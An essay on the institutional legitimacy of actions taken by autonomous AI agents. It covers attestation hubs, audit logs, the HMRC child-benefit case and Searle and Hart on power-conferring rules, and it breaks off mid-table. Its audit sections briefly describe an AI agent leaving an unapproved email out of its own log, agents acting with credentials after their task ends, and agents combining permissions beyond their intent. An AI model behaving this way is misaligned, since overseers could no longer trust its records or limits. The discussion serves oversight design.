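# Institutional legitimacy of actions executed by autonomous AI agents

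## Approval, execution and the checks between them

The institutional legitimacy of actions executed by autonomous AI agents is a question in law, political philosophy and AI governance. It arises when software changes someone's legal or institutional position, for example by awarding a permit, stopping a payment or signing a contract, without an official or manager reviewing the case first. Usually someone approved the action earlier, often by approving a general rule that covers it. People disagree about whether that approval makes the action legitimate if the software did exactly what was approved. They also disagree about who is accountable if the action turns out to have had no proper basis.

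Organisations have long let machines act on standing instructions. A bank, for example, pays a direct debit every month without anyone looking at it. AI agents extend this practice to work that used to need a person. Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that legal rules on authority, consent and negligence mostly presuppose a person who decided to approve or perform an action, while in many AI workflows the decisive step now happens without human verification. Governments are moving in this direction too. Kannan K reports in *The Indian Express* that the United Arab Emirates plans to shift half of its services and operations to AI agents within two years, and Albania has given an AI system the title of minister.

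### What an AI agent is

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the existing definitions nebulous and decline to pick one in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used products. Here, an AI agent means software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on other systems. Words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for what a computation does, as Staufer and colleagues also stress, and don't imply intention or consciousness.

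Someone gives an AI agent a task in ordinary language. While the agent is running, a language model chooses which actions to take, how many and in what order. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a financial-analyst system that queries a database, fetches market data from an outside service, runs a calculation and emails the result. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the underlying loop, in which the agent gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. The outcome becomes part of the context for the next round. Ordinary software around the model, called the "harness", runs the loop and executes each action the model selects.

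A conventional program follows steps that its programmer set in advance. An AI agent's steps can differ between two runs of the same task, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Anyone who approves such a task therefore approves a goal and some limits, but usually not a known list of steps.

Whether the software can change anything matters most for this subject. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, distinguishes read access, which lets an AI agent retrieve information from a system, from write access, which lets it modify what the system holds. Staufer and colleagues included a system in their index only if it had write access to a computer and could make at least three tool calls (uses of outside software) without help. A program that can only read and report leaves any further action to someone else. Staufer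 and colleagues also point out that chatbots often do harm when a user acts on their output, whereas an AI agent can do the harm directly.

Programs used in public administration have mostly been advisory. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describes the earlier generation as flagging risks, summarising files or ranking options for an official, who then decided. In practice, the line between informing a decision and shaping it is blurry. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a system that produces risk scores for child-welfare screening. Santoro counts it among the tools that already do more than inform, since a score can steer the person who reads it, though a person does still read it.

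Kannan K gives an example of how a service might move from providing information to performing administrative acts. India's agriculture ministry runs a chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra, that answers more than 8,000 questions a day from farmers about government schemes. With agentic functions, it could also look up a farmer's records, fill in an application and submit it. Submitting an application is an administrative act, and it needs an authority that answering a question about a loan scheme does not.

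The same software can run with very different levels of human involvement, and IMDA's framework distinguishes four. A person may direct and approve every step. A person may work alongside the AI agent and approve the significant steps, such as a payment or a write to a database. Approval may be required only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount. Or the AI agent may complete the task without approval, and people observe and perhaps audit the results later. Nearly all the hard cases in this subject come from this last arrangement.

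AI agents can now complete long tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. A time horizon describes a task's difficulty, not how long the agent takes. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

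The test tasks come mostly from software work, though, and are tidier than most jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents complete on their own 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Neither set of numbers comes from a benefits or permit office. But many administrative cases take an official less than two hours, so length is no longer much of an obstacle to giving an agent a whole case, from opening the file to changing the record.

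### How institutions act

An institution here means a body or practice with rules about who may do what and what an act counts as. Examples include ministries, courts, companies and chess federations. Under a school's rules, a head teacher's signature on a slip counts as permission to go home early, but the same name written by a pupil counts as a forgery.

Institutions seldom leave an important act to one person. Suppose a company wants to buy a €30,000 printing machine. The board's rules give the head of purchasing the power to commit the company up to €50,000, and she approves the purchase. A clerk in accounts enters the transfer, but the bank will not release the money until a second manager countersigns. That manager has the invoice and can ask for the delivery note or refuse to sign. The process involves four jobs: holding the power to commit the company, approving the purchase, carrying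 out the payment, and checking or refusing it. In a small firm one person may do several of these jobs, but a countersignature provides no check if the same person gives both signatures.

Approval is an act by which someone in an institution permits an action, or a class of actions, in advance. A head of purchasing who approves a printing machine knows the supplier, the price and the purpose. If she approves "all repairs under €500", she permits hundreds of payments she will never see, for breakages that have not happened yet. Institutions could hardly function without general approvals like this, but the approver has considered only the rule, so any scrutiny of an individual case has to come from someone else.

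Some of that attention comes from institutional checks, which are steps at which a person or body other than the one acting can verify, question, refuse or reverse an action. The manager's countersignature is one. Another is a court clerk's review of an order freezing a bank account. If the name on the order does not match the account holder, the clerk sends it back. The clerk has no power to freeze accounts and may have no opinion on whether this one should be frozen, but the order goes no further until someone corrects it. Other checks come after the action, as when an auditor reviews last year's payments or a tribunal hears an appeal and restores a benefit.

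A check does not have to produce refusals to be real. The second manager may countersign 999 transfers out of 1,000, and the step still differs from a formality so long as the manager looks and could say no. (Whether people in that position go on looking is a fair question, and the answer is sometimes discouraging.)

A clerk who carries out a decision may also catch errors in it, as a side effect that no procedure mentions. The clerk generally has to read some of the file, and may happen to know that the payee died in March. When an organisation passes the task to software, it loses this check, quite possibly without anybody having decided to give it up.

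### An invented example: 4,000 suspended payments

The following case is invented.

A benefits office approves a rule to suspend payment when two databases disagree on an address. It gives an AI agent the rule as its instruction, with read access to both databases and write access to the payment system. Overnight, the agent suspends 4,000 payments without any official seeing a case. The databases do disagree in all 4,000 cases, the agent has touched no other payments, and no intruder has tampered with anything.

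This task is unimpressive for an AI. METR would not count it as a long task, because it treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and comparing two addresses takes much less than an hour. A conventional script could do most of it. The AI agent is useful for the untidy records, where it has to decide whether "Flat 2, 14 Mill Road" and "14/2 Mill Rd" are the same home, which a clerk would once have decided. The questions this example raises would also apply to the script, but they are more pressing for AI agents because agents can take over much more of the work that clerks did.

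In IMDA's terms, the office has chosen the arrangement in which the AI agent operates and people only observe. A stricter setting might not have helped, depending on how the office worded it. IMDA's example of a critical step is a payment above a predefined amount. A suspension is not a payment, so a rule worded that way would not have required approval for any of the 4,000 suspensions.

The example resembles a real case, although that case involved data matching and no AI agent. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began comparing Child Benefit records with Home Office travel data to find claimants who had left the country. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) records 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout and estimated gross savings of £60 million, against an initial assumption of £128 million for the year.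 HMRC also handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, a summary of the findings, reports that over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* gives a higher figure, reporting that HMRC incorrectly suspended benefit for around 13,700 out of 23,800 families, with about 9,600 ineligible and 500 cases unresolved. It attributes the errors to travel records that included unused airline bookings, such as that of a family who turned back because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

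HMRC apologised and changed its procedure. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that HMRC now gives families flagged by the system a month to confirm that they still live in the country before suspending any payments. This adds a check, carried out by the claimants, between the match and its effect.

The invented office has no such step, and its 4,000 suspensions raise five questions.

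Each suspension was correct in the sense that it matched the rule. But a claimant who has lived in the same flat for ten years, and was suspended because someone mistyped their postcode in one of the databases, would probably not call the suspension correct.

Someone at the office approved the rule, but approving a rule may require different authority from stopping a particular person's money. It is not obvious whose authority the AI agent was exercising when it stopped the money at three in the morning, or whether it was exercising anyone's.

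This month's payment did not arrive. The claimant's right to it may have been validly suspended, or the right may still stand and the office is late in paying.

Legitimacy here depends on whether the office had the right to exercise power over these 4,000 people in this way. Whether they are willing to tolerate it and whether the paperwork is sound are separate questions.

When an AI agent suspends a claimant's payment because of a mistyped postcode, responsibility could fall on the manager who approved the rule, the staff who connected the agent to the payment system, the company that supplied the agent, or whoever maintains the database containing the error. Each of them can truthfully say that they never decided to suspend this claimant's payment.

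## What correct execution proves and what it leaves open

All 4,000 suspensions at the invented benefits office were correct executions. An execution is correct when the action matches its approval, stays within the approval's limits and meets any conditions the approval states. Judging this requires comparing the action with its approval. Stopping a payment because two addresses differ is correct if the office approved a rule about addresses, but not if the rule was about dates of birth.

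Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, turn the idea into a formal test. They describe an execution by three things: a contract C, a record of events T, and a replay context R, which holds the software versions and inputs that someone would need to run the same steps again. The contract names the principal (the person or organisation the AI agent acts for), the permitted kinds of action, the policy in force and a period of validity. It also says where to look up whether anyone has revoked it. The execution passes when the record is well formed (WF) and five more checks succeed:

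PoE(C, T, R) = 1 ⇔ WF ∧ I₁ ∧ I₂ ∧ I₃ ∧ I₄ ∧ I₅ₐ

I₁ requires a valid, unrevoked permission at the start of the run. I₂ requires a further permission, within scope, for each action that has an effect. I₃ fails if anything changes after a refusal. I₄ fails if someone has altered or reordered the events, and I₅ₐ fails if the recorded inputs and versions don't agree with the replay context. These conditions compare a run with its contract but don't assess whether the contract was good. Rhodes and Kang therefore accept that a contract authorising harmful actions produces a valid, harmful execution.

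### Identity, authorisation and the single action

Security systems usually establish which AI agent is making a request (identity) and which resources it may use (authorisation). Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) argue in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* that these checks do not determine whether the agent should take a particular action in the circumstances.

In their example, a shop's AI agent may refund up to €200, and a customer asks for €150. The agent has valid credentials and the amount is under the limit, so both checks pass. But the shop may want a manager to review the case first, the customer to consent explicitly, or no refunds at all during a busy season, and a standard authorisation system can't detect those requirements.

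Whether the €150 refund is a correct execution depends on what the shop approved. If it approved refunds up to €200 but required a manager's agreement above €100, a refund made without that agreement is incorrect, even though the agent's access rights allow it. If it approved only the €200 limit, the same refund is correct, even if the owner is annoyed to find out about it.

Kaul and colleagues propose AgentBound, a framework that tries to put such expectations in writing. Before each action, it checks three sources: the permission delegated to the AI agent, a set of rules signed by the agent's owner, and the receiving service's description of what the action does there, including whether it can be undone. Each source returns "permit", "review" or "deny", and the strictest result applies. A manager's agreement can satisfy a "review", but it cannot raise the €200 limit. Kaul and colleagues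 have designed a benchmark for the framework but have not yet reported results. The approach also depends on someone anticipating the busy season and writing it down.

Execution-time authorisation is a decision about a single action, made just before the action takes effect. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) describes a version in which software rewrites each proposed action in a standard form, evaluates it against the policy and the current state of the system, and then permits, defers or denies it. The tool that performs the action accepts only a signed decision tied to that exact action. In Fatmi's tests on a single computer, all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed, and a million duplicate requests led to no double executions. Duplicates matter for refunds because a second payment of €150 to the same customer would pass an identity check and a limit check, even though the shop approved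 only one. Fatmi explicitly leaves the correctness of the AI agent's intent out of scope.

### Evidence from independent sources

Some conditions concern facts that the software running an AI agent cannot check, such as whether a doctor's licence is still valid. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, borrows a solution from older institutions. A prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration, each confirmed by a separate authority, but nobody supervises the doctor's reasoning.

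In Salfeld-Nebgen's model, the AI agent can plan freely but cannot carry out certain high-risk actions itself. Instead, it collects attestations and takes them to a "hub", which decides whether the action goes ahead. An attestation is a signed statement by an independent source that a condition for the action holds. In the worked example, an AI agent has finished a new software feature and seeks to release it to users.

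First the AI agent declares its intent to the hub. The hub replies with a random identifier for this one request and a list of the attestations it needs. The agent then goes to three services, which run automated tests, hold the code reviews, and scan for security flaws, respectively. Each service returns its findings with its own name, the request's identifier and an expiry time, and signs it all with a private key. The agent has no access to these keys, so it can't forge the evidence it carries. In the example, the testing service attests that the tests passed and ran 94.2% of the code.

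The hub runs four checks on the package before it considers the policy. It checks each signature against a public key it already holds for that service. It checks that every attestation carries the identifier of this request, so evidence for an earlier release can't be reused. It rejects attestations that have expired, and it rejects the request if any required attestation is missing.

The second of these tests, binding, guards against a real kind of attack. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp) describes a deployed system that signed the authorisation and the request separately. An attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. The fix was a single signature over both.

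Only then does the hub apply the policy. It permits the release if all of these hold:

- the tests passed
- coverage is at least 80
- at least two reviewers approved the code
- no review comments remain unresolved
- the scan found no critical vulnerabilities and no high-severity ones

The evaluation is deterministic, so the same attested facts always give the same answer. If only one of the two required approvals is present, the answer is no, and the AI agent cannot contest it. If the answer is yes, the hub either performs the release or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do it. The hub then adds the decision and the evidence to a log in which each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of earlier ones, so changes to old entries can be detected.

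When a condition involves a calculation, such as a drug dose, the AI agent may run approved code and submit a proof that it ran the code correctly. A completed action also produces a signed receipt, which can serve as evidence for the next action. In Salfeld-Nebgen's prescribing example, the hub refuses a prescription for a patient who transfers from elsewhere unless a receipt shows that the patient's medical records have already been released.

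### What a third party can establish from the record

Months later, an outside auditor can use the log to verify the signatures again, confirm that the attestations belonged to the request, and rerun the policy to get the same answer. For a given release, this establishes that three named services attested certain facts and that those facts satisfied the policy in force. The auditor doesn't have to rely on the AI agent's account for any of this, which is an improvement on an ordinary activity log.

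It is harder to establish that nothing else happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The policy requires a person to approve each email with an attachment before the agent sends it, using a server that records the recipient and a fingerprint of the file. The mail gateway separately records what goes out.

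For one email, the logs from the AI agent, the server and the gateway all match. For another, the agent's chat window recorded a click on "confirm", but the server has no approval on file. If the server's log is complete, that email alone contradicts the firm's claim. Zhao also imagines a batch in which the agent's signed log passes every cryptographic test and lists three emails, while the gateway's log lists four. Either the agent or a person using the same account might have sent the fourth, and the auditor can't tell which without another record.

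Signatures protect the entries in a log, but they don't show whether an entry is missing. Zhao proves this by comparing two hypothetical months. In the first, every email had its approval. The second is identical except that the AI agent sent one extra, unapproved email and left it out of its log. If no independent record picks up the extra email, the auditor has the same documents for both months, and so can't reliably certify that every email was approved in the first without wrongly certifying the same claim for the second. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

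Completeness therefore depends on how the organisation configures the system. Rhodes and Kang show that the record is complete if only one component holds the credentials to change anything, and it must log each change before making it. A leaked password breaks this guarantee. Under their security theorem, an execution can pass the test while breaking its contract only if someone forges a signature, two fingerprints collide, or the installation fails, for example by leaving an action unrecorded. Mathematics makes the first two very unlikely, but preventing the third depends on ordinary administration.

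A receipt's value as evidence also depends on who signs it. *CATP* (2026) describes receipts signed on the computer where the AI agent runs, and acknowledges that such a receipt cannot independently prove the order of events there or that the host is honest. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives the action signs instead, so neither the agent nor its operator can forge a receipt without stealing a service's key. Bucci and Lu add in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that a record's value as evidence depends on how an organisation generates it, protects it and makes it available for review. I expect these practices to matter at least as much as the cryptography in a benefits dispute.

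### Wrong rules and false facts

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the model leaves out, among other things, whether the policy itself is right. The hub enforces whatever rule it has, and the organisation remains responsible for getting that rule right.

An Australian case shows how a system can execute a rule correctly after the law has changed, though it involved conventional automation rather than an AI agent. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined a system that cancelled income support when job seekers persistently missed their obligations. Until 2022, the law required a cancellation or reduction in such cases if there was no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the law so that officials had to consider the person's circumstances first. The system went on cancelling automatically, and a perfect log would have shown it applying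 the old rule as designed. In total, 964 people lost their payments before the employment department paused cancellations under that provision in July 2024. Quality assurance at the two agencies involved missed the error, and the Ombudsman found their actions contrary to law.

The facts can also be wrong, because a signature shows only that a source made a statement, not that the statement is true. A stolen key or a compromised source can produce false records, but an honest source can mislead too, as the unused airline bookings in HMRC's travel data did. According to the National Audit Office, people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the land border with Ireland also looked as if they had never returned. Even if the airlines had signed every record, the data would still have wrongly suggested that these families no longer lived in the UK.

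HMRC knew that the data alone could not settle residency. In its 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs of continuing UK employment, which removed 12% of the matches. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. The National Audit Office estimates that 54% of the matches investigated in the pilot were confirmed as ineligible, against 38% in the rollout, though it warns that other changes make the two hard to compare. In Salfeld-Nebgen's terms, HMRC dropped a required attestation from the policy. The hub's completeness test would not have caught this, because it checks only for attestations the policy still requires.

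### The gap between check and use

A fact can stop being true between the time a source attests it and the time the action happens. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the software example, suppose the review service attests at noon that no comments remain unresolved, and the attestation is valid until 12:05. At 12:02 a reviewer leaves a comment about a serious bug. If the AI agent submits the attestation at 12:03, the hub still permits the release.

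Expiry times limit this gap but don't close it. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests short validity periods for facts that can change abruptly, or a fresh check immediately before execution. Even a fresh check leaves a brief interval before the action. Bucci and Lu point out that someone may revoke a permission while an AI agent is using it, and recommend that organisations decide beforehand whether an action under way may finish.

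Authority can become outdated, as facts can. Writing for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that develops digital identity specifications, Bucci and colleagues argue that organisations should evaluate authority when an action happens, since the reasons for granting it may have disappeared by then. They use the term "ghost execution" for cases where an AI agent keeps acting with valid credentials after its task has ended. They also want organisations to check whether the person who granted the permission can still withdraw it, since that person may have fallen ill or become unreachable.

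*AgentEnvelope* (McPhillips, 2026) proposes recording whether a command's signature is valid separately from whether the command is legitimate. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that a single author submitted independently, and has no standing as a standard. For example, a robot has a signed command to pick up trolley 4 at bay 7, but the trolley has moved to bay 4. The report on the command marks the signature as valid but "legitimacy" as denied because the trolley is in the wrong place. The robot may notice the mismatch and refuse to act, but its own observation isn't enough to get the permission renewed. A warehouse feed and a dock safety controller have to confirm the new location, and a separate evaluator then approves a corrected command.

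McPhillips uses "legitimacy" to mean that an authority is still admissible under current policy, evidence and conditions. This is useful to record, but much narrower than the right to exercise power over people. The evaluator could mark every action under a policy as allowed even if the office that adopted the policy had no right to do so.

### Valid instructions, wrong results

Bucci and colleagues sort failures of delegated authority into five types. In four of them, someone grants too much authority, keeps no adequate record of it, fails to enforce its limits at the moment of action, or confuses knowing who is acting with knowing that they are still authorised to act. The remaining type, which they call authority not properly interpreted, matters most for correct execution. The instruction and authorisation are valid and the AI agent carries out the instruction correctly, but the result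 still violates what the person meant or what the system's policies require.

A person asked to fetch milk may bring back the wrong kind. People usually clear up such misunderstandings by asking, but an AI agent with no way to raise doubts carries on and may repeat the mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

A better-worded approval would often turn the failure into an ordinary breach. If the shop owner writes down the rule about managers, the unwanted refund becomes an incorrect execution that a hub can block. But natural language leaves a lot to context, and the person writing an approval can't foresee every context. Each added condition turns some of these failures into breaches, and some will generally remain.

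Salfeld-Nebgen's model has the same gap at the first step, where the AI agent declares its intent. The hub checks the conditions for the declared action, but not whether the principal wanted that action. An AI agent that misread its instructions could request the release of the wrong feature, collect three valid attestations and get permission.

A harmful goal can also be carried out through a series of permitted steps. Each step has its own identifier, evidence and decision, and the policy for one step need not depend on the others. Bucci and colleagues describe a related problem in which an AI agent combines several permissions to do something that none of them was meant to allow. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this to a doctor who writes a procedurally flawless prescription for an illegitimate purpose, and recommends human review of novel or unusual patterns. Receipts help where a policy requires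 one step before another, but someone has to know which combinations to look for.

### The 4,000 suspensions with better evidence

Suppose the benefits office rebuilds its system on Salfeld-Nebgen's model. The office first has to classify a suspension as an action that needs evidence, because the hub governs only the actions on its list. Each database then signs the address it holds for a claimant, and the policy permits a suspension when the two addresses differ.

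All 4,000 suspensions would go through again. The claimant with the mistyped postcode would lose her payment based on two genuine signatures, because one database does hold the wrong postcode. The policy tests whether the records differ, but the office presumably wants to know whether she has moved, and neither database attests to that.

If the AI agent compares the addresses itself and decides that "Flat 2, 14 Mill Road" and "14/2 Mill Rd" are different homes, it is producing part of the evidence for its own action. The office could have a separate service make the comparison, or require proof that an approved program made it. That proof would show that the program ran as approved, but the program could still be wrong about whether the addresses are the same home.

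Other people could face mistaken suspensions because of timing. If the databases attest their addresses at six in the evening and a clerk corrects one at seven, a suspension at three in the morning would be based on a difference that no longer exists. Making attestations expire after an hour would prevent this, but it would require collecting 8,000 new ones overnight. Salfeld-Nebgen warns that such overhead may be disproportionate for routine operations.

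Correct execution also leaves open whether the manager who approved the rule intended so many suspensions. The manager may have pictured a few dozen a week. Each of the 4,000 suspensions satisfies the policy, but the policy sets no limit on their number. HMRC set such a limit when it restarted its travel-data checks in March 2026. The National Audit Office reports that the department capped new cases at 50 a week and raised the cap to 100 in late April.

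An auditor with a complete log and a separate record from the payment system could confirm that the AI agent suspended these 4,000 payments and no others, and that the databases disagreed each time. That would rule out an intruder, a software fault and an agent that exceeded its instructions. The claimant could accept all of this and still dispute the suspension, arguing that she never moved or that the office had no power to stop her payments under such a rule.

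## The power to make an act count

A claimant who argues that the office had no power to stop her payments accepts that it did stop them. She objects that changing a database field does not by itself suspend anyone's entitlement, any more than writing the head teacher's name on a slip gives a pupil permission to go home.

### Moving money, editing a register

A tenant owes €500 in rent and, because of a typing error, sends €500 to a stranger. The bank has carried out the instruction exactly, but the tenant still owes the rent. A debt can also end without any money moving, for example when the landlord forgives it in conversation. Even a transfer that reaches the landlord could be rent or a loan, and the bank's record of the amount, time and accounts may look the same either way.

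Registers work in a similar way. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, a debate with Searle (Smith and Searle, 2003), the philosopher Barry Smith imagines a man who kills the owner of a house, hides the body and alters the registration documents so that nobody can easily contest his claim. Everyone now treats him as the owner, but he isn't. Smith also points out that an IOU only records a debt, so a borrower who burns the note still owes the money.

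Smith cites a case from East Germany, where officials between 1945 and 1949 blacked out old titles in the land registers or removed the pages, then wrote in new titles. After reunification, earlier owners made claims. On the island of Rügen, the office handling these disputes reported that up to twelve people were claiming the same property.

Some legal systems require an entry in the register to transfer land. But the entry has that effect because of a rule, and the rule normally covers entries made by a registrar, not by anyone who obtains the password.

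### Counts-as rules

John Searle, the other philosopher in the exchange, sums up such rules in the formula "X counts as Y in context C". X is something anyone could observe, such as a raised hand. Y is a status that carries rights or duties, such as a bid, and C is the setting in which the rule applies, such as an auction. In a classroom, the same raised hand counts as a request to speak. In *What Is an Institution?* (2007), Searle defines an institution partly by collective acceptance of such rules.

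Acceptance matters because the object can't perform its function through its physical properties alone. Unlike a knife, which cuts because of its shape, a twenty-dollar bill buys things only because people accept it as money.

Smith objects that counting as something is different from being it, since all the murderer's neighbours regard him as the owner and they are wrong. Searle replies that anyone who calls another person the real owner is relying on criteria that the institution ranks above people's current beliefs, so being the owner still means counting as the owner under those criteria. He adds that he meant the formula as a memory aid, not a definition. A status can also outlast whatever created it, as when a spoken promise still binds days after the words were said.

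The claimant could rely on either philosopher. Her entitlement began when the office validly awarded the benefit, and changing a field in the payment system may hide that entitlement without ending it.

The office's rule about mismatched addresses is a different kind of rule, one that specifies what the AI agent should do. In *Status functions and institutional facts* (2015), Searle calls such rules regulative, because they govern behaviour that would be possible without them. His example is "Drive on the right." Constitutive rules, such as the rules of chess, create new kinds of act. Without them, people could push pieces of wood around a board, but nobody could win a game. The office also needs a constitutive rule, which approving the instruction doesn't supply. Under that rule, a change made by this procedure, on this official's authority, would count as a suspension.

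Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala argue that constitutive rules reduce to regulative ones. In their simplified version of property, each of two people follows an instruction to use a piece of land if he occupied it first, and to leave it alone if the other did. Searle objects that these instructions contain no right to the land. The word "right" appears only when Hindriks and Guala summarise them. Even if the reduction works, it needs instructions for everyone who deals with the land, including the neighbour who must keep off. An instruction to one AI agent does not change what anyone else is entitled or required to do.

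### Rules that confer powers

In *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argues against the theory that all laws are orders backed by threats. Criminal statutes require people to do or avoid something whether they like it or not, while the rules on wills, contracts and marriages give people a way to get something done if they want to. England's Wills Act of 1837, for instance, requires a will to have two witnesses. Someone who forgets the witnesses breaches no legal duty, but the document has no legal effect. Hart argues that buying, selling and marrying would be impossible without such power-conferring rules, because these acts consist in the valid exercise of legal powers.

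Hart distinguishes rules about who may use a power, rules about the form its use must take, and rules about what rights and duties it can create and for how long. The law governing the invented benefits office might allow only officers of a certain grade to suspend benefits, require written notice, and limit a suspension to four weeks. If nobody included these conditions in the AI agent's instruction, the agent could follow the instruction correctly 4,000 times while breaking all three conditions.

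An act is valid when it has the institutional effect it purports to have because the actor satisfied the rules for producing that effect.

Hart thinks some theorists are confused when they treat nullity, the legal term for an act's lack of effect, as a kind of punishment. If Parliament abolished the penalty for an offence, people could still understand the prohibition. But if a will without witnesses were as valid as one with them, there would be no witness requirement. Likewise, a football league that counted missed shots as goals would have no scoring rule.

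Courts complicate this because an order can be binding even when the court exceeded its power in making it. The County Courts Act of 1959, for example, let county courts hear claims for the recovery of land with an annual value of up to £100. If a judge made an order about more valuable land, it still bound the parties until a higher court quashed it. Hart explains this by the needs of public order. Such an order, he notes, may be impeccable on both the facts and the law, but it is still defective because the wrong court made it. Similarly, even if all 4,000 claimants had moved house, the suspensions could still be defective because the wrong body ordered them.

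The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld paired each legal power with a liability. A person is under a liability, in this sense, when someone else can change their legal position. Jones, Artikis and Pitt, in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, trace the systematic study of these relations to Hohfeld. When a supplier offers to sell a printing machine for €30,000, the buyer gains the power to create a contract by accepting. The supplier is under a liability until the offer lapses or the supplier withdraws it.

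The claimant is under a liability if the office has the power to suspend her benefit. If the office lacks that power, she has the opposite of a liability, an immunity, even though the AI agent has write access.

### Power without permission, and the reverse

Computer scientists needed these distinctions once they began to write rules for software that trades or negotiates. In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published a formal account of "institutionalised power", in which people in certain roles can create certain facts by performing a specified kind of act, because the institution's rules make the act count. In *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Artikis and Sergot apply the idea to NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods online, and distinguish power from permission and from physical ability.

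Jones and Sergot's main illustration is a priest, an example they took from the logician David Makinson. The church authorities forbid the priest to marry a couple if only one of them belongs to the religion, unless both promise to bring up their children in it. If he marries them without the promise, he may be reprimanded or worse, but they are still married, because he had the power to marry them even without permission. If he is too ill to hold the ceremony, he still has the power but lacks the ability.

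NetBill provides the reverse case, in which a merchant has permission to act but lacks the power. Under one version of its rules, a merchant may send a customer up to ten unsolicited quotes, but has the power to issue a quote only to a customer who asked for one. A customer who accepts an unsolicited quote therefore doesn't create a contract. Conversely, a customer is forbidden to accept a valid quote they can't afford, but accepting it still creates a contract.

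Artikis and Sergot call an action valid if and only if the agent performing it has the power to do so at that moment. They therefore distinguish sending the message "I accept" from accepting a merchant's offer. Anyone with a connection can send the message, but the merchant has to deliver only if the sender had the power to accept.

Technical vocabulary makes this harder to see. In computing, write access is often called "write permission", but in the terms used here it is an ability. Jones and colleagues make a related criticism of role-based access control, a widely used standard that attaches permissions to roles. Its descriptions of a role also mention qualifications, authority and responsibility, but don't clearly explain how these are related. An administrator who gives an AI agent the role "benefits officer" in the payment system has not appointed a benefits officer.

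### A model with two layers

In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) represent ability and power side by side so that designers can find mismatches before a system goes into use.

The operational layer covers what the actors can physically do, and Marino and colleagues model it as a Petri net. A Petri net is a diagram of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which can happen only when certain places hold enough tokens. When a transition happens, it takes tokens from some places and adds tokens to others.

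A token in a place called "goods", for example, means the goods are still there. The distribution of tokens at a given moment is called the marking, M. Each transition is an action, and the model lists which actors can perform it.

The institutional state, I, is the set of powers and duties in force at a given moment. It contains pow(a, t) if actor a has the power to do t, and duty(a, t) if a has a duty to do t. A list of rules specifies which powers and duties each action adds or removes.

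An actor has an ability when the action is one of theirs and the tokens it needs are in place now:

can(a, t) at M ⇔ t is one of a's actions, and M has the tokens that t needs

A situation is operationally grounded when nobody holds a power or duty that has become impossible to use or fulfil. The action needn't be possible immediately, as long as some sequence of events could still make it possible:

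pow(a, t) or duty(a, t) is in I ⇒ t is one of a's actions, and t can happen now or later

A situation has formal institutional legitimacy when every actor has a power for everything they are able to do:

can(a, t) at M ⇒ pow(a, t) is in I

These formulas assume that each power or duty concerns a single action. The general definitions also allow alternative ways of using a power or fulfilling a duty. Marino and colleagues call a situation "aligned" if it meets both conditions.

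The model has no separate category for permissions or prohibitions. It could represent the sick priest, but not that the healthy one disobeyed his church. A designer also has to leave out actions that need no power, such as reading a file, because the model would otherwise report them as faults.

### The broker and the consigned goods

Marino and colleagues illustrate the model with an owner who leaves goods with a broker to sell. The owner can end the arrangement, and if the broker becomes insolvent, a creditor can seize the goods. The example is loosely based on a reported dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection and greatly simplifies consignment law.

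To sell, the broker needs the goods, an active mandate and an instruction from the owner, each represented by a token.

| Event | Who does it | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Owner's powers to instruct and to terminate; broker's power to sell; creditor's power to bankrupt the broker | – |
| Instruct | Owner | Broker's duty to sell | Owner's power to instruct |
| Sell | Broker | – | Broker's duty to sell |
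| Terminate | Owner | – | Broker's power to sell; owner's power to terminate |
| Bankrupt | Creditor | Creditor's power to seize | Broker's power to sell; creditor's power to bankrupt |
| Seize | Creditor | – | Creditor's power to seize |

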